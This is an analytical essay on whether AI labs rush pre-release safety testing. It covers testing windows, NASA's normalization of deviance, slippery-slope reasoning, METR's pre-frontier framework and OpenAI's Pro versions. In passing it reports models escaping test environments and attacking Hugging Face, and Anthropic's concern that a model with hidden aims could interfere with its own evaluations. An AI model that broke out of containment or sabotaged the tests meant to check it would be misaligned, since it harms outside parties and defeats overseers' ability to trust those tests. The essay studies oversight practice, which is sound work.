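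| GPT-5, August 2025 | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of work by METR | METR; miclchen | Alignment and misuse, which METR didn't assess |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Less than a week for the UK institute and Apollo Research | miclchen | The final version, since the UK institute had an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks for METR | METR, via miclchen | OpenAI's own testing |
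| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days for the UK institute; a week for the US centre | Anthropic, via miclchen | Anthropic's own testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days for the UK institute; a week for the US centre | Anthropic, via miclchen | Anthropic's tests during training |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days for SecureBio | OpenAI, via miclchen | Every danger except biology |

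These figures don't show a steady decline. Only METR appears often enough to compare over time, and its testing windows at OpenAI got longer for a while. METR had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, then two to three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's promise of more time after GPT-4o was about its own process, so METR's short window with o1-preview four months later didn't strictly break it, though it doesn't suggest that OpenAI had time to spare.

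At Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, outside testers have had about a week or less from the start of the series, and the UK institute's time fell from 8 days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. Under an EU code of practice published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Since late 2024, only METR's access to GPT-5 has lasted that long, though its evaluation took three weeks.

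Gaps in the list could mislead in either direction. It includes only models for which someone published a duration, so a company that reports three working days looks worse than one that reports nothing or gives outside testers no access. As miclchen points out, access seven days before a launch doesn't necessarily mean seven days of testing.

The clearest case of testers having too little time is that of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The lack of time clearly contributed to this missing result, and whether a model deceives people matters more as models become more capable. METR did report on o1-preview after its six days, but said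 it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. A longer window might not have settled that.

### Time pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a short passage headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used Opus 4.6, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the systems that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems in a hurry. Anthropic warned that a model with hidden aims could interfere with the tests meant to catch it. It added that if development schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

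Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because the model may have helped repair some of the tests. Anthropic also had other evidence, including results from tools that examine a model's internal workings and observations of how the model behaved when employees used it.

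Anthropic's admission that it rushed its testing is probably true, because a company gains little by telling customers this. The admission also complicates the usual defence of short testing, that automation lets companies do the same work faster. Anthropic's staff relied on automation partly because they were short of time, and that made the tests somewhat less trustworthy.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

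In late September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI introduced no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. The article, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, also ran in The Straits Times and, at full length, in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

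The two employees said that workers had raised such concerns for months and had also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, the two said, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Other employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved.

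OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took any report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development, and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the newspaper's account of his reply, he did not deny the exchange about release dates.

The reporters saw messages from the employees, so the account is more reliable than one based on memory alone. But the article paraphrases the executives' answer without saying which of them gave it, and The New York Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Much of the article is about outside researchers who found security holes in OpenAI's corporate systems and felt that the company disregarded them. One group could have read employees' internal messages, and another found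 a bug that exposed users' chat logs. These cases may indicate how seriously OpenAI took security in general, but they aren't evidence about how it tested models.

The employees complained about supervision and, as far as the article shows, didn't say the tests were too short. Counting the days spent on testing would miss this kind of cut. A lab can run every planned test for the planned number of hours and still learn too little if nobody notices that the model has stopped doing the task and started exploring the network. But the executives' reported answer does bear on testing time, because it means the release date determined how OpenAI ran the tests, even though the results were supposed to help set that date.

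Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of its safety record, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was very bad but that other companies weren't much better. Such failures could have causes other than hurry. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left test systems connected to the internet.

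### More tests than before

Over the same years, some labs greatly increased the testing they report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages, and its card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 has more than 130. The Sonnet card gives results for six groups of hacking tests and for six tasks in one suite of AI research tests. The research tasks range from speeding up low-level code to training a four-legged robot in simulation.

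The range of tests has also widened. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used automated audits to assess thousands of transcripts, tested whether the model could sabotage work without attracting attention, and examined its internal workings. It also drew on trial use by employees and an outside group, and interviewed the model about its own welfare. A team called Takeoff Intel joined the biology and hacking teams in measuring dangerous abilities, and a separate team criticised their findings before the chief executive and another senior officer made the decision.

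Anthropic also tested several snapshots during training, including versions without safety training, and used the highest score any of them reached on each test of dangerous ability. This approach, nearly the opposite of the practice OpenAI's former employee criticised, makes Anthropic less likely to underestimate those abilities. Because Anthropic tested during training, much of the work happened before the final weeks, so the UK institute's three working days are a poor guide to how long Anthropic itself spent.

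External checks now also go beyond running tests. After the launch of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, using both its own measurements of the model and Anthropic's evidence. This kind of review doesn't have to fit into the last week before a release, but customers had already had the model for five days when Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February.

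A system card's page count measures how much the developer wrote, and even a long card may not discuss a bad result. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, considers that model's card far better than anything OpenAI or Google publishes. But he notes that the model's score for safely handling long conversations about biological weapons fell from 96% to 88%, and that the discussion around the figures doesn't mention the drop.

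A more serious problem is that Anthropic's tests have become less informative. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, so Anthropic can no longer use it to measure progress. The model also exceeded most of the automated test thresholds that Anthropic had used to rule out its models being able to replace a junior researcher. Anthropic then asked 16 of its employees whether Opus 4.6 could do such a job. None thought it could with the tools it had or would soon have, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. In one of the automated tests, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

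That last result suggests that much elicitation work remained. Anthropic probably put more effort into testing Opus 4.6 than any lab put into testing a model in 2023, but it still ended up less certain because the questions had become harder. A company in this position that keeps the same testing window is in effect cutting its testing.

The rest of the industry may not have followed the same path. The long system cards come from Anthropic, and a commentator who praises them says that its competitors do much less. The Financial Times story covers only OpenAI. There is good evidence of more testing at Anthropic and fair evidence of rushed testing at both companies, but very little evidence of either at labs that publish almost nothing.

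### Whether competition was the cause

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had around 50 employees and almost no public profile. The model was more powerful than any that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei decided not to release it and continued internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

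NDTV reports that Amodei has since told a podcast that Anthropic held the model back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. By his account, the race had begun once another company released one, and Anthropic then felt able to release its own. He thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He told Perrigo that the choice was like a prisoner's dilemma.

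Amodei's account is rare because he set the release date himself and has said on the record how a rival affected it. OpenAI's launch removed Anthropic's main reason to wait. But Amodei doesn't say that Anthropic dropped any test as a result, and Claude had months of extra testing. His account also makes his own company look good. It supports the idea that rivals affect when a model comes out, but doesn't establish how much testing a lab does before then.

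Releases have sped up. According to the dates in miclchen's list, OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then released six more models in the next 23 months. The list leaves out others, such as o3-mini and GPT-5.2, so the true pace was faster. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at intervals of 56 and 73 days. A lab that releases a model every two months can test each one for six months only if it tests three at once, which means the next two would already exist when it released one.

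OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes released models close together. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 both came out that November. Each company releases something every few months, so this will often happen by chance and is weak evidence that one was responding to the other. There is stronger evidence from September 2026, when, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after its researchers saw rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. That had nothing to do with safety tests, but it shows how closely OpenAI watched Anthropic.

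People who worked on the tests mostly blame the race between companies. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by thezvi on the Opus 4.6 card, said practices are becoming riskier because of the race between companies, and supposedly with China. Testers know how long they had, but they don't usually set the dates, so their accounts of motives are partly guesswork. One of the Financial Times's sources gave a slightly different reason, that there was more demand for the model. A company without rivals would also want to meet demand early, but competition adds a penalty for being late.

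OpenAI mainly attributes the shorter windows to automation, which could in principle account for all of them. A test that took months to design for GPT-4 needn't take months again, so testing for known dangers can be faster. But automation doesn't explain why Apollo had no time to develop new experiments, or why (if Adler is right) OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned its best models. It also doesn't fit the executives' reported answer to the two employees, since there would have been no need to hurry the tests if automation had made them quick enough.

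Another explanation is that each model is now a smaller step beyond the last, so each needs less testing. Anthropic made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.8, which it judged no more advanced than a model it already had, Claude Mythos Preview. As a rough illustration, if a year's progress used to come in one model with six months of testing and now comes in six models, each would need a little over four weeks of testing to keep the total the same. External testers have usually had one or two weeks. A lab's own testing may well make up the difference, since what its staff learn from one model carries over to the next.

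But the steps between models aren't always small. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, stayed at about 81%, while the score on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, rose from 37.6% to 68.8%. A lab that looked only at the programming score would have expected little change. Somebody has to test a new model to find out how large the step is.

Some of the evidence comes from leaks, and testers who thought they had too little time have more reason to contact a journalist than those who thought they had enough. Insiders may also see only part of the process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. Any single anonymous complaint is therefore open to doubt, and the six-months-to-days comparison should be treated as rough. These doubts don't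 apply to what the companies themselves concede, or to the dates on which METR and the UK institute got access. OpenAI's own representative called the GPT-4o schedule squeezed, and Anthropic wrote about time pressure in its own system card.

Labs have therefore very likely hurried some tests to meet release dates, and rivals are likely a large part of why those dates are so hard to move. Competition can't explain everything, however. OpenAI gave METR six days with one new model and three weeks with another less than a year later, although competition hadn't eased and DeepSeek was among the new challengers. A company under pressure can still choose how much testing to fit in before a launch. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public by the summer of 2026, which gave them some reason to hurry even without rivals.

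## The argument that skipping tests on a safe model sets a precedent

People who object to skipping tests on a model that is probably harmless are usually worried about later models. They accept that skipping some tests does little harm now, but argue that it changes what people expect. Staff see a launch go ahead without the tests, managers plan the next launch on that basis, and rivals and regulators begin to regard the omission as normal. They expect that the company will then test a more dangerous model less than it otherwise would have, and may miss something important.

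Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, raised this kind of worry when the company released o3-pro without a separate system card. o3-pro is a version of o3 that does more computation for each answer, and OpenAI said the o3 card covered both versions because they used the same underlying model. Brundage thought OpenAI should say so if it had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time, and he warned that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink get more dangerous each day". Researchers made a similar criticism of the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. They thought the model very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but called the lack of published safety tests "a bad precedent".

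Brundage's warning would hold even if skipping one test never led a company to skip another, because a company that is equally careless with every model runs a growing risk as its models become more capable. The precedent argument adds the claim that being careless with one model makes a company more careless with the next.

Arguments of this form are common in law and politics, where people call them slippery slopes. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes them seriously, though many people dismiss them. His *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you may find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even if A doesn't logically imply B and there is a clear line between them, because other people may not draw the line there. Someone deciding about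 A therefore has to estimate how good A is, how bad B would be, and how much A raises the chance of B.

### What one skipped test might cost

Those three estimates allow a rough calculation, here with invented figures. Suppose that skipping some tests on today's model saves the company 1 unit and adds 0.1 units of expected direct harm. Considered alone, the skip has a net benefit of 0.9 units. On a later model, skipping the same tests adds a 2% chance of a harm of 10,000 units, an expected loss of 200. If today's skip raises the chance of the later one by 5 percentage points, say from 20% to 25%, it adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 units to the expected loss, more than ten times the net benefit.

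Skipping the tests breaks even when the rise in probability times 200 equals 0.9, so any rise above 0.45 percentage points makes skipping a bad decision. The expected loss is larger if several equally dangerous models follow. If the effect halves with each release, the expected loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20.

This result depends almost entirely on setting the later harm at 10,000. If the harm is only 100, the expected loss from skipping is 2, and skipping today is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a later skip by more than 45 percentage points. A company that would bear only 1% of a 10,000-unit disaster also faces a loss of 100, so it could accept every step of the precedent argument and still skip the tests.

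The low break-even point is also a problem for people who make the argument, because nobody could measure an effect that small. Distinguishing a 20% rate of skipping from a 25% rate by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,100 releases that followed a skip and as many that didn't. Similarly, Volokh left detailed case studies out of his article because it is generally very hard to tell whether A caused B or B would have happened anyway.

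An argument that needs so small an effect can also be used against almost any cut in testing, even dropping a duplicate test that nobody ever learned anything from. Volokh points out that people accept police departments even though they have led to police states in some places. He adds that a first step can make a later one less likely. Gun registration, for example, might energise gun-rights groups and make a ban harder to pass. If skipping tests caused enough outrage to lower the chance of a later skip by 5 points, the same calculation would give a benefit of 10. So the calculation can't settle the dispute without evidence about how one skip leads to another.

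### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known study of such a process is about the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost with its crew on 28 January 1986 after O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares that accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, which she helped to investigate. She calls the process that preceded both accidents the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards.

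Engineers first found erosion in the O-rings on the second shuttle flight. Every mission had some unexpected problem, so the erosion didn't stand out much. The engineers looked for the cause, tried to fix it and flew again. One fix was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Flights with less damage or none often followed a flight with damage, which convinced the engineers that the fix had worked. When the damage went beyond the range they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed so unusual that they didn't expect a repeat. Eventually erosion became so common that it looked like a sign that the machine was working as predicted. In Vaughan's account, a first decision that leads to no obvious failure "sets a precedent upon which future decisions are based".

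Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had launched shuttles 24 times without losing one. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if each launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of getting through all 24 (0.96²⁴). AI companies can learn even less from a run of harmless releases, because the next model is more capable than the earlier ones, whereas NASA was flying much the same machine each time.

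Pressure to keep to the schedule made the problem worse. NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it didn't give engineers the time or money to thoroughly analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers knew about the erosion and held a formal review before every launch. However, they relied on the project engineers for both the data and the judgement that the risk was acceptable, so the review confirmed what the engineers had already decided. A committee that approves AI releases has the same weakness if it sees only the tests that staff had time to run.

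In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on the first accident, Vaughan concludes that NASA's disastrous mistake wasn't caused by misconduct. Staff followed the rules and believed this meant they had done everything possible for safety. If she is right, conscientious people at a lab are less protection against a gradual slide toward less testing than one might hope, because they may have good reasons for each step.

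Before the Challenger accident, worried engineers wrote memos about the O-rings. Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch, but the history of foam damage contains no such memos. NASA had classed damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter at the design stage, so foam strikes never looked like a new danger. Similarly, staff at an AI company may protest when managers drop a test the company has always run, but hardly notice the absence of one it never introduced.

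The comparison with AI is limited because NASA's engineers had damaged seals in front of them and misjudged what the damage meant, whereas a lab that skips a test has no result to misjudge. A closer parallel would be a lab that keeps getting alarming test scores and each time raises its threshold for alarm. Vaughan also chose cases that ended in disaster. She acknowledges that hindsight hides the accidents NASA prevented, and that researchers know less about organisations that reverse a slide like NASA's. In later work, including Vaughan (2023), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, she uses air traffic control as a contrasting case because it mostly gets things right. Her research shows that the process can happen among careful people, but not how often a first exception leads to a second.

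### How one skip could lead to another

"Precedent" could mean several processes inside and outside a company, and they would leave different traces.

Habit is one way that skipping tests could set a precedent. According to Vaughan, newcomers either accept an established practice without question or object to it, are told "this is the way we do it here", and go along. People who have defended a decision in front of colleagues also find it harder to reverse. Volokh adds that busy people treat a rule's existence as evidence that it is right, which is often reasonable, since somebody presumably thought about it. They may also credit a policy with a good result that had another cause. If a company skips its tests and nothing goes wrong, staff may conclude that the tests were unnecessary, when the model would have been harmless with or without them.

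If skipping tests has become a habit, a company is likely to keep skipping the same tests even when it has time to run them, and its managers are likely to offer less justification each time. But repetition alone doesn't prove habit, because a company that skips tests twice may have been careless from the start, like some players in the experimental race who made an unsafe first move and kept making unsafe moves.

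Losing skilled staff can reduce testing even when managers want more of it. NASA cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights, and gave more of the work to contractors, which left many of its own experts supervising from a desk. It hired safety staff again after Challenger, but budget cuts later removed many of them, and each safe flight made the cuts seem more justified. An AI company that stops running biology tests could lose the specialists who know how to judge a model's answers, and its test software may no longer work with the next model. If so, tests that depend on skilled people should decline most, while automated ones continue as before. The loss would also persist after a change of management. Skipping one round of tests probably wouldn't cause this loss if the testers kept their jobs and were only busy with other work.

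Release schedules can have a similar effect without changing anyone's opinion of testing. Volokh illustrates the mechanism with a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both, but 30% of each of the last two groups vote no because of the expense. The cameras pass with 56%. Face recognition would have got only 42% if voters had faced the full cost of the system. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, so 60% vote for it without anyone having changed their mind about privacy.

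Suppose a lab plans its launches around a week of testing. It promises customers a date, books computing capacity, and schedules the next model's training to start straight afterwards. Five weeks of testing would then be more disruptive than before the lab made these plans. If this is the main mechanism, testing should last about the same number of days however dangerous the model is, and get longer mainly when a launch slips for other reasons. Frequent releases also make it harder to keep documentation up to date. Zvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* describes an OpenAI employee explaining that the card covered a weaker version than the released one because progress was so rapid.

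Rivals may copy a company's decision to skip tests, but only if they know about it. If they do copy, cuts should spread soon after they become public, and visible omissions, such as a missing system card, should spread more readily than weak efforts to elicit a model's capabilities. Staff who change jobs may also spread cuts that were kept secret. Copying is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since two companies under the same pressure may independently cut their tests at the same time.

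People outside the companies may also come to expect less of them. Volokh argues that voters spend little time on small changes, and that reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence than something new. If so, reporters will probably cover the first missing system card prominently and the fifth hardly at all, even if the fifth model is the most dangerous.

People's idea of a moderate position can also shift. In an experiment that Volokh cites, half the participants judged a mid-priced camera a better deal than a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive camera to the choice, more than two and a half times as many chose the mid-priced camera as the cheap one. Three days of testing may look poor beside three weeks, but it can come to look like a reasonable compromise if some companies release models without any testing.

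A skipped test also leaves later testers without a baseline. Labs often decide how much to test a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If nobody tested the earlier model, a careful company would have to test the new one more thoroughly, which is the opposite of what the precedent argument predicts.

The danger is that a company will clear a new model by comparing it with the previous one, even if the previous one was never fully tested. Suppose the company tests one model in full, then clears each of the next five because it is at most 20% more capable than the one before on some general measure. The last could be about two and a half times as capable as the tested model (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), although no single step looked large. If companies do this, we should see long chains of models cleared by comparison, with full tests becoming rarer.

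### Testing in proportion to risk

The main objection to this argument is that companies are right to test some models less than others. Specialists who can judge a model's answers about biological weapons are scarce, and a lab that spends as much of their time on a small, weak model as on its most capable one will test the capable one less well. In the numerical example, the company saves 1 unit by skipping tests on today's model. If it spends that unit on testing the later model and so lowers the chance of the 10,000-unit harm by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of 10, which cancels the whole expected loss from the precedent. Insisting on full tests for every model could therefore make a disaster more likely.

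A light test also doesn't have to set a precedent. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, observe that decisions in law, ethics and public policy usually need a justification, so slippery slopes depend largely on the reasons people give. A company that tests a model lightly because it had no time before the launch could give the same reason for every later model, however dangerous. A stated rule that only models scoring below a set limit get a light test avoids this, because it commits the company to testing the others in full.

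Volokh makes a similar point about constitutional rights. If people trust the courts to block a total gun ban, they can support gun registration without worrying that it will lead to one. Without such a limit, they may vote against a measure they like because they fear the next one, so society loses a useful measure. A lab likewise loses a useful option if it can never run a light test for fear of what it might do next time.

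METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows what such a rule could look like. It is a template for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A company may rely on cheap tests if it meets three conditions. Its models must score below a set level on every general benchmark in a list covering subjects such as mathematics and programming. They must also score below set levels on benchmarks related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data.

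If any of these conditions fails, the company must immediately move to full evaluations, which are far more demanding. To show that a model can't do a dangerous task, testers have to try as hard as a criminal with a copy of the model and its code might, which could include training it further on harmful tasks. The company repeats the full process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it fully evaluated. METR also lets a company argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that has already been tested. But the fourfold limit counts from the last fully evaluated model, so a company can't rely on a series of small comparisons indefinitely.

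A company that followed this template would have a good answer to the precedent argument, at least on paper. Its staff would know in advance when the heavy tests begin. METR asks for forecasts of when models will reach the limits, so the company would have months to hire specialists instead of learning the week before a launch that it needs them.

However, a rule can justify a light test but not skipping tests altogether, because a company can't tell which side of the line a model is on without testing it. The light test also has to be good enough to detect a model that has crossed the line. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities and recommends setting the limits low to allow for this. Weak elicitation could still keep a model's score below the limit, and the company would then skip the evaluations that might have revealed the mistake.

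The company also sets the threshold itself. METR leaves the scores in its template blank for each company to fill in. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A company facing competition has a reason to choose a high threshold, or to raise it when a promising model scores just above it.

METR's template would make such a change to the limits visible but wouldn't prevent it. An internal committee reviews any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes it in a log. An outside auditor receives the benchmark scores every few months but can't veto the limits. If a model scores above the limits, a third party has to approve the conclusions of a full evaluation. A company could avoid that outside check by raising the limits, which only its own committee controls.

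Tying the limit to a date can help keep it fixed. METR suggests, as an example, limits below what the best models could do in early 2024. If a company instead defined "pre-frontier" as some distance behind the current best model, the limit would rise every time a rival released a stronger one. The company could then lightly test a model as dangerous as one that had needed full tests the year before.

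A company that can resist cutting important tests today may not resist tomorrow, although people who trust a stated rule often reason that it will be able to. Volokh answers the political version of this argument by pointing out that the later "we" may be different people, with other preferences, who are unwilling to stop even though they still can. A safety team might write a strict rule and mean it, then leave the company before the rule becomes hard to follow. Volokh's constitutional limits work because a court can enforce them against a legislature that has changed its mind. A company's own testing policy lacks that protection if the company can rewrite it. In the numerical example, a rule would have to cut the rise in later skipping from 5 percentage points to less than 0.45 for today's light test to be worth it. A rule that managers can't easily change might do that, but one they can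 amend in two weeks probably wouldn't.

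## Whether later models inherited earlier omissions

If skipping tests sets a precedent, a company that gets away with an omission should repeat it in later models, and perhaps its rivals should too. AI companies have left out tests or reports often enough since early 2025 to allow a rough check. The longest run of cases involves the "Pro" versions that OpenAI sells alongside some of its models.

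### OpenAI's Pro versions

A Pro version is the same underlying model, set to work on a problem several times in parallel before it answers. It costs more and takes longer, but it usually does better on hard questions. OpenAI has handled the safety tests differently from one Pro version to the next.

| Pro version | Release | What OpenAI published about its safety |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Nothing separate; OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card |
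| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | The standard model's results as "strong proxies", plus separate biology tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | The standard model's results as "strong proxies", plus some separate biology and hacking tests |

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it repeated the biology tests on Pro because the standard model was already near the "High" threshold for biological danger and extra computation can raise scores. So by August 2025 OpenAI had recognised that a Pro version might be more dangerous than the model it had tested. Yet it published no such tests for the next two Pro versions in the table. It may have run some privately, or seen less need for them. GPT-5.4, for example, already counted as High for hacking, so a somewhat better Pro version would have needed the same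 safeguards unless it reached Critical, the highest level.

Outsiders were slow to notice the gap. Two researchers found it in early 2026, after accidentally running a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard GPT-5.2, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected. It scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for OpenAI's own results to compare and found none. They guessed that for about two months GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model available for some biology tasks that could help either medicine or weapons.

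These researchers called the release of GPT-5.4 Pro a bad precedent that March. They thought a catastrophe was unlikely, mainly because OpenAI puts safeguards around all its hosted models, such as classifiers that block requests about weapons. They said they would bet significant money that OpenAI hadn't tested Pro as thoroughly as the standard version, but they had no direct evidence.

Readers soon pointed out that the practice was older than the researchers had thought. The researchers corrected their post to say that it went back at least to o3-pro, that other people had already complained about it, and that Pro was probably the standard model with extra software around it. They still wanted a small independent team to test such systems after release. The correction makes the omission look more persistent, since it had lasted through several generations, but less serious, because OpenAI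 had at least tested the underlying model.

OpenAI's defenders go further and argue that Pro gives attackers little they couldn't already get from the standard model. Anyone can ask the standard model the same question many times and have a model pick the best answer, so OpenAI's tests of the standard model should already account for this. If they do, testing Pro separately wastes time.

Whether later models inherited earlier omissions depends on the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a hacking challenge counted as solved if any of the standard model's 12 attempts succeeded. This scoring is probably more generous than letting Pro make 12 attempts, since Pro would also have to recognise which one had worked. But the standard model got only one attempt in a test of designing DNA sequences, so its score there is a much weaker guide to what Pro could do.

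With GPT-5.5, OpenAI again relied mostly on the standard model's results, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the Pro setting could materially change the risk. Most of the results support relying on the standard model. In the DNA test, Pro beat a freely available design program 16.5% of the time and the standard model did so 13.8% of the time, both far below the 80% that OpenAI would have considered significant. When asked to pick the one working protein out of five candidates, both versions succeeded less than 1% of the time. OpenAI didn't run the hacking challenges on Pro because the standard model's scores were already too high for a higher score to be informative.

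The result was the opposite on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print and that someone making a biological weapon would need. Experts score 80%. The standard GPT-5.5 scored below that once OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. A lead of less than two points is little evidence that Pro could make a weapon as well as an expert, but anyone using the standard model as a proxy would have wrongly concluded that Pro scored below the experts. OpenAI gave Pro's score in a sentence under the chart but left it off the chart.

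The missing tests of GPT-5.4 Pro also made GPT-5.5 Pro slightly harder to judge, because they left it without a baseline. In a test of general biochemistry, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30 percentage points between models would need investigation. GPT-5.5 Pro's rise of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 was well within that limit, though it is about 27% of the earlier score. But OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5.4 Pro, so this compares a new Pro version with an old standard one, and readers can't tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from the Pro setting.

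OpenAI took a more general approach with its next models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots many scores against the amount of reasoning, so a reader can see whether more computation is still helping, which a single score wouldn't show. However, Zvi's *GPT-5.6* describes a setting above the highest reasoning level, called Ultra, in which the model can start other agents to work for it. A curve for one model reasoning longer doesn't necessarily predict what a group of agents can do.

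OpenAI also planned a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra for paying users, The Next Web (2026) reported at the launch. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the release but doesn't mention Pro, so it doesn't show whether Pro was tested separately. Astra already counts as Critical for hacking, so Pro couldn't cross a higher threshold there, but it could still be better than the standard model at other dangerous tasks.

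OpenAI has kept relying on the standard model's results for its Pro versions, but the amount of separate testing it reports for them has gone up and down. GPT-5.5 Pro got more published tests than any earlier Pro version, which would be hard to explain if each omission had simply made the next one easier. The increase came seven weeks after the complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may have been responding to that complaint, or it may just have gone back to what it did with GPT-5.

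### Reports that came after the release

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the system card weeks later. Before then, the AI newsletter Transformer asked about safety testing, and OpenAI supplied some information. OpenAI had evidently done some testing by then and published it late.

Google went further the next month, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone on 25 March. Transformer pointed out that the word "safety" didn't appear in the announcement. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, includes the remark in the timeline of its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. By the time the six-page card appeared on 16 April,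 Google was calling the model a "preview" and had said it would make the model widely available to American college students.

Calling a model "experimental" is a poor reason for leaving out its safety report, because the label can apply to a model however dangerous it is. OpenAI's reason for leaving out a report on o3-pro at least covered only variants of a model it had tested. Google could call any new model experimental, and it used the label for one it advertised as its most capable yet. The label also doesn't make a free model any harder for a criminal to use.

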